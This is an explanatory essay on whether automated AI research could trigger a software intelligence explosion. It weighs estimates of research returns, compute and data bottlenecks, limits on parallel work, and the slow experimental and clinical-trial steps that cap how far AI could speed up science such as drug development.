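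The equation itself may also be a poor fit for AI research. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. An AI workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that avoids this problem, but it is harder to fit to data.

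Fixed computing power for experiments could outweigh all of these corrections. Forethought reduces r by a quarter to allow for it. Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation divides r by three, which would put all of their estimates below 1. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data wouldn't settle much, and would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software.

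### How quickly would a fading loop fade?

Since r could be on either side of 1, it helps to work out what happens in each case. Forethought's model does this with a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

p determines how quickly the doublings get shorter when r is above 1, or longer when r is below 1. It is the product of λ, which accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the weight given to thinking as opposed to experiments. Forethought's middle values for these are 0.6 and 0.5, so p is 0.3.

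For the starting point, Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that progress becomes eight times faster once AI takes over the research, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The factor of eight is a guess that Forethought describes as conservative. Five AI researchers were asked how much such systems would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers imply about a tenfold speedup in software. A simple economic calculation gives a fifteenfold speedup. Forethought chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

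If r stays at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. The first 20 doublings take five and a half months, and by then the pace has risen from 8 to 16 times the old one. The next 20 take half as long. Because r never falls in this example, the doublings never stop, but together they take only about 11 months, at which point the pace in the model becomes infinite.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the last, so the pace falls slowly from its initial 8x. Software doubles between 15 and 16 times in the first year, compared with four times at the old pace, so the first year averages roughly 4x. The pace returns to the old rate after about 24 doublings, which take 30 months. By then software has improved by a factor of about 17 million, which would have taken six years at the old pace.

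A fading loop can therefore still produce a real speedup. At first, it would be hard to tell apart from an accelerating one. After three months, software would have doubled about nine times with an r of 1.2 and about six times with an r of 0.7. Software progress is hard to measure, so a company might not know for several months which kind of loop it had started.

These speedups are in software alone. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and the rest from growth in computing power. A year of software progress at 4x on fixed hardware would then equal only about two years of overall AI progress. The company would make more progress if it kept adding hardware.

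A 10x year is much harder to reach with a fading loop. Even with an initial jump of 32x, Forethought's highest figure, an r of 0.7 gives a first-year average of only about 7x. With a jump that large, an r slightly below 1 could still be enough. An r of 0.9 would give a first-year average of about 15x, if that much improvement is possible.

In an example from Forethought's earlier essay, software initially doubles in a month and r is again 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in just under a year, and progress in later years is much slower. Progress slows faster than in the example above because the essay's calculation ignores duplicated work, which amounts to setting p at 1. If r stays at 0.7, a lower p also means that ideas get harder to find more slowly, so any slowdown or acceleration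 is more gradual.

### Why better AI and cheaper AI are both necessary

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, questions this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli points out that the equation implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its output per unit of computing power.

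If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit how much it can speed up research. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, and on the share of tasks AI does, which rises only if AI becomes more capable. At that elasticity, even unlimited AI labour could increase research output only about sixfold if AI does half the tasks, or about 370-fold if it does 90% of them.

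If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, progress still eventually slows, but for a different reason. The company has a fixed number of chips, so the same amount of AI labour has to cover all the tasks AI can do. People can move to the remaining tasks, which helps for a while, but the number of AI researchers doesn't grow and ideas keep getting harder to find.

This leads to two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. Both of the following ratios must exceed 1:

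efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − elasticity) × growth rate of research effort)

Efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

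To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four published measures of efficiency, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions. By this combined measure, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The running-cost measure alone would give a ratio of about 1.4.

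Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, based on how long people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software, which gives an estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

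That figure may be too high. If each doubling removes 60% of the remaining human work, hardware and software together should remove more than 90% of it each year. Progress at Anthropic appears to have been slower. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude did 1% of the company's research work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. The remaining work shrank by about a quarter in those five months, whereas Tadepalli's rate would have removed about two-thirds of it. A model that succeeds half of the time doesn't free people from a task, since someone has to check the result and deal with the failures. The 60% also rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and a fit that includes tasks longer than one hour gives about 30%. No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With the lower fit and no substitution between tasks, the capability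 returns would be only about 0.5.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Progress exploded in the 49% of simulations where both conditions held. In another 37%, AI's capabilities improved fast enough but its efficiency didn't, and in 7% the reverse happened. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that it isn't a probability.

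The simulations are more informative about which input matters most, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of cases. Progress never exploded in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it exploded in 85% of those in the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

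The model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and counts only the computing power that runs them. This makes an explosion look easier than it might be. Two other simplifications make it look harder. The model assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe full automation. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The growth rates also cover different periods, with the rate for staff starting in late 2022 and the rate for running costs covering April 2024 to November 2025.

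### Could the acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that AI is unlikely to go through a long period of accelerating improvement. He thinks predicting such a period is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and that what we know about growth counts against it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, citing the eighteenfold rise in chip research as an example, that a single slow step can hold back an entire process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the hardware and software behind it, because the ratings of chess programs have risen only linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

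The estimates of r are a good reply to the argument about ideas, because r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Chips had an r of about 5 despite the eighteenfold rise. For AI software, most central estimates are above 1, contrary to what Thorstad's argument would suggest, although nearly all of the ranges extend below 1.

Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to dismiss. His chess example is open to objection, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a steady rise may not be slow in any useful sense. But if more efficient training produced only slightly better AI researchers, Forethought would have no reason to double r to account for capability, and its estimate would drop below 1. Thorstad is also arguing about growth that continues through many doublings. Past data can't show that r would stay above 1 for that long,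 and everyone who estimates r expects it to fall eventually.

Using Ho and Whitfill's central figures, averaged over the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This result depends on r staying at about 1.4 while software improves several hundredfold. It also assumes that AI already does all the research at the start, that experiments and data impose no limits, and that more efficient training translates into proportionally more, or better, AI researchers.

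The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at roughly the recent pace of software progress, with no initial jump. With an eightfold jump like Forethought's, the pace would pass 10x within weeks. If r were below 1 and there were no jump, the pace would only fall.

Research reaches the tenfold pace only at the end of the year and a half. The nine doublings in that time would have taken about 40 months at the old pace, so the average speedup is only about 2.4x. A year that averages 10x would come afterwards, but in the equation software becomes infinitely good just two months later. How much of that year's progress could happen depends on how far software is from its limits and on whether AI researchers can test their ideas fast enough to reach them.

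## Could AI research outrun its computing power?

A company with millions of AI researchers could still spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers have to test most ideas for better models by running experiments on chips, and the number of chips is fixed in the short run. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power.

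Even with more chips, some steps have to happen in sequence. Training a model is a long series of small adjustments, each of which starts from the result of the last. At about three months per training run, a company that finishes each run before starting the next can train four generations of models a year, however fast its research. It could cut the run to nine days, but on the same chips that means a tenth of the computation. At the recent pace of growth in effective compute, this sets the model back by about a year's progress, which the company could recover in five weeks with a 10x research speedup, or six months with a 2x speedup. Some improvements, such as code that makes an existing model run faster, don't require training a new one.

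### How far thinking can replace experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the problem with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

pace of software progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ)

"Compute" here means experiment compute, and both inputs and the pace start at 1. The weight α is how important compute is at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well thinking and compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ therefore means an elasticity below 1 and a cap on the pace.

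Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and thinking grows without limit. If ρ is −0.2, the thinking term shrinks to zero, because a negative power of a huge number is tiny. That leaves 0.5^(−5), which is 32, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start, even with an endless supply of superhuman researchers. If ρ is −1, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.5^(−1), which is 2.

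| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 900 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7x | 4x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 30x | no cap |

The third column uses the 900-fold increase in thinking from Forethought's definition of full automation. Changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the cap 32-fold, but this change less than doubles the pace when there is 900 times as much thinking.

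The cap also depends on the weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, the cap at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32x to 7.6x. Duplicated work could lower it too. If the formula describes research effort rather than progress, and λ is 0.6 as in Forethought's model, the equal-weight cap falls from 32x to 8x. These caps apply only at the start, because the pace drops further as ideas get harder to find.

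### Are factories a good guide?

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps of roughly 2x to 100x. Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end early. With equal weights, that value caps the pace at just under 6x.

Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to machinery in the data typically varies only about twofold, but automation would multiply the amount of thinking by orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a business hires more workers, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking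 AI systems might reorganise their research in this way within days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that researchers need only one route around the shortage. They could learn from smaller experiments, end failing ones early, generate better training data, or improve the software that lets a finished model use tools. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research, but with several routes to better AI, the best one might be enough.

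Davidson gives a lot of weight to how low the implied caps on the speedup are. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, he finds a cap below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. This comes close to assuming the answer, since the question is how much abundant thinking would help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as at least five orders of magnitude of growth in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. At the recent pace, that much growth would take five years of overall AI progress, or about ten years of software progress if software contributed half. He says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early on, but in the table,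 900 times as much thinking gives 10x at one end of that range and 30x at the other.

### What the spending of AI companies suggests

The main evidence on the elasticity used to come from manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead estimated it from data on AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computing power should buy a lot more of it per employee. They estimated the elasticity from the size of this shift.

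Whitfill and Wu tried this two ways and got opposite answers. The first method used raw computing power as the input to research. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means thinking and computing power can easily replace each other.

The second estimate used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, which suggests that people could not replace it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable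 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking produces no extra progress without extra experiments.

If the elasticity is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on thinking must exceed 1. A weight of one-third would require an r above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If the elasticity is below 1 and computing power is the fixed input, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

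Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research used a third as much computing power as its training runs in every year. This holds the number of large experiments constant, even though the second method depends on how that number changes. The figures for computing power also look far too low. They imply that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing for research in 2024, when it spent at least $1 billion. The elasticity would come out the same if the figures were too low by the same factor every year, but that factor may have varied.

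The first method has the better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

If researchers can learn enough from experiments on models of a fixed ability, better software relieves the shortage of computing power. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many of these experiments. Because both inputs grow together, the loop can accelerate with an r above 1 even if neither input can replace the other. This benefit disappears if experiments must stay close to the size of the latest model. More efficient software then improves the experiments and the full training run by the same factor, so the company can run no more experiments than before.

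Davidson thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the limit. However, the computing power researchers could use in an experiment grew throughout that period, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

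Some methods work only on large models. One of the AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. Experiments on the smaller models could have led researchers to abandon a method that later became standard.

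A company could avoid the problem by keeping its models at a fixed size. If it trained them with a hundredth of its available computing power, it could run far more experiments at close to the size of its models. Software efficiency has tripled each year, so making up for the smaller training run would take about four years at that pace, or five months at ten times that pace. The strategy would fail if the abilities the company needs appear only in larger models.

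### Estimates of the first jump

The same researchers, five current or former employees of leading AI companies, estimated how much faster AI progress would be after full automation. In their scenario, 30 copies of each employee think 30 times as fast, computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, and running the copies doesn't reduce the computing power available for experiments. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for chips.

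Their answers, from March 2024, ranged from three years of progress in two years to sixty years of progress in three. One expected the first three years of progress to take less than four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. On that forecast, research would start at 10x and soon fall to a little over 2x, averaging below 5x in the first year. Only the sixty-year forecast works out at 10x over the first full year.

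Much of the disagreement was about how much more AI could get out of each experiment. Estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at the smallest useful scale. Forethought used its own professional networks to find the five people who gave estimates, and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly quick progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started from the related question of how fast researchers would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer among six AI safety researchers was 60% of their current pace, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading AI companies relies more on computing power.

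A person who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the 40% answer to this larger cut and estimated that progress per hour of work would fall to 22%. Multiplying that by 30 gives a speedup of about 7x. Without their adjustment, the same method gives about 14x.

They then multiplied the 7x by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. After reducing the result because copies of one system might share blind spots, they got 26x, with a range of 8x to 139x. The figures for extra researchers and blind spots are guesses. A second method gave 24x, but it doesn't independently check the interviews, because it starts from the same five people's answers. A third multiplied the gains from various improvements and gave 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland judged too high. They settled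 on 25x for software progress, and have since replaced the forecast with a newer model.

A thought experiment approaches the question by imagining a company with much less thinking than today's. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of computing power, 10 million chip-years:

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
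| Researchers | 800, none above today's median | 4,000 of mixed ability | 200,000, all world-class |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company stands for a year of work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less than the ordinary one, despite its enormous supply of chips per person. If so, the argument goes, the automated company should outperform the ordinary one by about as much as the ordinary one outperforms the slow one. The inventor of the thought experiment estimates the automated company's speedup at 10x or more, with a best guess of 20x.

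One objection is that the comparison is unfair to the slow company. AI companies have adapted their methods to their mix of people and chips, and an ordinary training run takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked with few people and many chips would have developed other methods and done better.

The comparison also assumes that cutting the amount of thinking slows research by the same factor that an equal increase would speed it up. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, this is true only if ρ is 0. If ρ is −0.2, a 900-fold cut in thinking slows research by a factor of 88, but a 900-fold increase speeds it up only 10-fold. The inventor answers that nothing makes the speed of human thought special. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than humans could have used the same reasoning to predict that thinking at human speed would accelerate research only a little.

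A 2026 argument gives another reason research could speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. After full automation, each new chip could run AI researchers as well as experiments. One simple calculation assumes that thinking and compute have equal weight, that r is about 1.33, and that thinking grows twice as fast as before. Research inputs then grow 1.5 times as fast, and the fading loop triples the effect, making software progress 4.5 times as fast. Overall AI progress would be a little under three times as fast. If r were 1, software progress would be three times as fast and overall progress twice as fast. All these figures assume the chip supply keeps growing at its old rate.

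Critics of the argument doubt that fast thinking is enough. Today's language models gain deep new skills mainly through training, so an AI researcher might reason for the equivalent of years without learning what a person would learn in that time. Those skills would have to wait months for the next model. Another objection is that good judgement about experiments comes largely from having seen many earlier ones, so an AI system that matches human researchers would not choose much better experiments than they do. But it could read the records of every experiment at the company, which no person has time to do.

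### Work that cannot all happen at once

A shortage of computing power is only one reason why a larger workforce might not help. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests in parallel, but someone would have to develop it first.

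Trammell adds a limit that standard growth models leave out, on how much research a field can usefully do at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes simulators, faster chips, and software that divides work among AI systems and combines their results. Whichever is scarcer, research inputs or parallelization technology, determines how much effective research takes place.

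Once AI systems do all the research, there are three possible outcomes, provided that r is above 1:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the explosion happens as in the standard models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

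An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. The estimates of r come from a period when, in Trammell's view, research was usually limited more by the number of researchers than by how much work could be done in parallel. They therefore provide little evidence about the limit on parallel work.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit sharply, but only once. Research could also speed up without adding more copies, if AI systems became more intelligent or companies trained them to think in more varied ways than today's copies do.

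Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI systems the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show when extra systems begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

### Where training data could run short

An AI system can generate training data for tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, it can write thousands of mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train its successor on them. This also works for games and for code that has to pass tests. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

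It is much harder to check automatically whether someone has chosen a promising research direction or managed a large computing cluster well. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Some is unspoken knowledge, and some would come from studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

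Davidson is more optimistic, because people learn from far less data than AI systems do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that self-driving cars have needed. If AI researchers discovered a similarly efficient way of learning, a small amount of human data might be enough for each new skill. He also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Human learning proves that such efficiency is possible, but it doesn't prove that AI systems could discover how to achieve it within months.

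Spending more money has helped only a little where experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. For environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He told Transformer that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

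In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a related case against forecasts of a 100-fold speedup. He argued that better data drives most progress in training methods, and that finding it takes intuition and luck. His team discovered by chance that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also made a model better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning has produced its most superhuman results in closed worlds such as the board game Go, and Lambert thought AI research was too messy for similar results.

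Lambert also doubted that companies short of computing power would let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it, and he predicted no obvious acceleration for the next few years. These predictions have held up less well than his point about data, because OpenAI has shifted research compute to coding models and the pace at Anthropic has doubled.

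## Can laboratories and clinical trials keep pace?

Unlike AI research, most sciences depend on processes that nobody can speed up with better software or more chips. Cells divide at their own rate, patients take months or years to respond to a treatment, and engineers need years to build a particle accelerator.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If nobody can shorten a share s of a project's time, and the rest of the work goes a times as fast, then for the whole project:

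speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/a)

If a share s of a project's time can't be shortened, the speedup never exceeds 1/s, however fast the other work goes. Suppose a project takes ten months, and four of those are spent waiting for mice to age. If the other work goes ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 months, a speedup of 2.2x. If the other work takes no time at all, the project still takes four months, a speedup of 2.5x. A 10x speedup needs a fixed share of 10% or less. At exactly 10%, the other work would have to be instantaneous, and at 5% it would have to go 19 times as fast.

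*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to an imaginary three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months in the laboratory, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes. The paper assumes that future AI could do the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, a 10x speedup, and most of that time is waiting. If AI speeds up only the thinking and writing, the laboratory work still takes 12 months and the speedup is about 3x. These results depend heavily on the assumed three months of waiting, since six months would limit the speedup to 6x however fast the other work became.

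### Where the time goes in drug development

Drug development has some of the longest waits, and they are well documented. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department's policy office, ASPE, estimated how long an average drug spends in each stage before the next one begins:

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Work before human trials | 31.2 | 27% |
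| Phase 1, which tests safety and dose | 16.6 | 14% |
| Phase 2, which looks for early signs that the drug works | 27.2 | 23% |
| Phase 3, a larger test of safety and benefit | 25.9 | 22% |
| Review by the regulator, the FDA | 16.2 | 14% |

The total is 117 months, or almost ten years, and human trials take up 60% of it. If trials stay as long as they are now, the speedup is capped at about 1.7x, even if drug design and FDA review take almost no time. A 10x speedup would require the whole process to fit into 12 months, but the trials alone now take 70. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* suggests an even lower cap. It reports that successful drugs in 2011–2020 spent 9.2 years in the three trial phases and 1.3 years in review. With the same 31 months of earlier work, that gives a cap of about 1.4x.

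The fixed share of the timeline is smaller if it includes earlier research. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. The median time from the start of research on a drug's biological target to approval was 36 years, with the first human trial about 28 years in. If only the last eight years were fixed, the speedup would be capped at 4.5x. But much of the earlier research also involved slow experiments, so the true cap is probably lower.

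Trials can be much shorter than usual. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years across ten years of European approvals. Two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, about 11 times faster than the median. However, the virus was spreading so quickly that a few months were enough to show that the vaccines worked. Showing that a treatment for a slow disease works would take longer.

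Easier rules alone have made a smaller difference. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* compares drugs the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, had a median clinical development time of 4.9 years, compared with 7.2 years for drugs outside the special programmes. That is a speedup of about 1.5x, though some of it may reflect differences between the drugs.

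### Faster drugs or more drugs

These caps limit how quickly one drug can reach patients, but a field can make more progress each year by developing more drugs at once. If AI allowed companies to start trials of ten times as many equally good drugs from next year, approvals would continue at the old rate for about seven years, while the first of those drugs went through trials and review, and then rise tenfold. The first decade would produce as many new drugs as 37 years at the old rate, an average speedup of 3.7x, although the field would be running at 10x by the end.

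Companies would have to find the volunteers, though. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply that each approved drug needs about 5,300 people in trials, because seven out of eight drugs that enter trials fail. At that rate, approving ten times as many drugs would take ten times as many people. If AI picked only drugs that succeed, each approval would need about 2,100 people, so the same number of volunteers would be enough for two and a half times as many approvals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that AI could also make recruitment harder. If it designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to choose from.

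Working in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. Ten rounds of three-month mouse studies, each designed using the results of the last, take two and a half years no matter how many laboratories are available. One of the main disagreements between optimists and sceptics is how much of biology consists of such sequences.

### The case for tenfold faster biology

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He approaches the question by considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when other inputs, such as data and laboratory time, remain scarce.

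Amodei thinks the returns are high because a few discoveries matter so much. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei believes most such discoveries are independent of one another, so AI systems could work on many at once and find them at least ten times as often.

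His examples are all discoveries that worked, which makes the missed opportunities look more obvious than they were. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many curiosities, and a biologist who pursued all of them would have spent most of their time on dead ends. AI could still examine many more such curiosities than people can, but it would have to test the promising ones in a laboratory.

Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because animal studies and new instruments need several rounds of trial and error. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, an average speedup of at least 100x. These views are compatible if the delays come first and many discoveries then arrive together, as in the example of ten times as many drugs.

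Amodei also expects better drugs to have shorter trials. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and measuring such a small benefit reliably takes a huge study. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through the whole process in about a year. This is plausible for a disease from which patients die or recover quickly. But ageing takes decades, and Amodei himself says we will need faster ways to test drugs against it.

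Some readers think Amodei is too cautious because he appears to assume that AI will remain only somewhat smarter than the best scientists for years. Far more capable systems might find ways around experiments that he considers unavoidable. He replies that each further gain in intelligence helps less than the last.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supports a similar speedup from nearly opposite assumptions. Amodei's argument depends on AI having scientific insights. In the paper's example, AI speeds up only the routine work, which is about 90% of science. The other 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another and take as long as before, so science as a whole can become at most 10 times as fast. The paper describes a tenfold speedup of the routine work as plausible, which would make science as a whole only 5.3 times as fast, so a century of progress would take about 19 years.

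In the basic model of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a century of technological progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which the model leaves out. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase they think necessary.

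The multiplication by ten is a guess, and it rests on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to think it often could. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data, and use simulations where they are accurate enough. People could run more experiments under AI direction until robots took over. All of this could reduce the number or length of the experiments, but some waiting might remain. If that waiting takes 40% of the original time, the speedup stays below 2.5x even with a ten-million-fold increase in thinking.

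Even if AI could explain experimental results almost as soon as they arrived, it would save little time where scientists already explain them quickly. Max Planck proposed the quantum hypothesis a couple of years after physicists had measured the spectrum of light from hot objects, and Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. However, a complete quantum theory took decades more, and AI might have shortened that time considerably.

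### Why more papers may not mean more progress

Science has already expanded enormously without progress obviously speeding up. The rate of scientific publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress were flat or falling. Scientists asked by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. In 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, compared with half in 2015.

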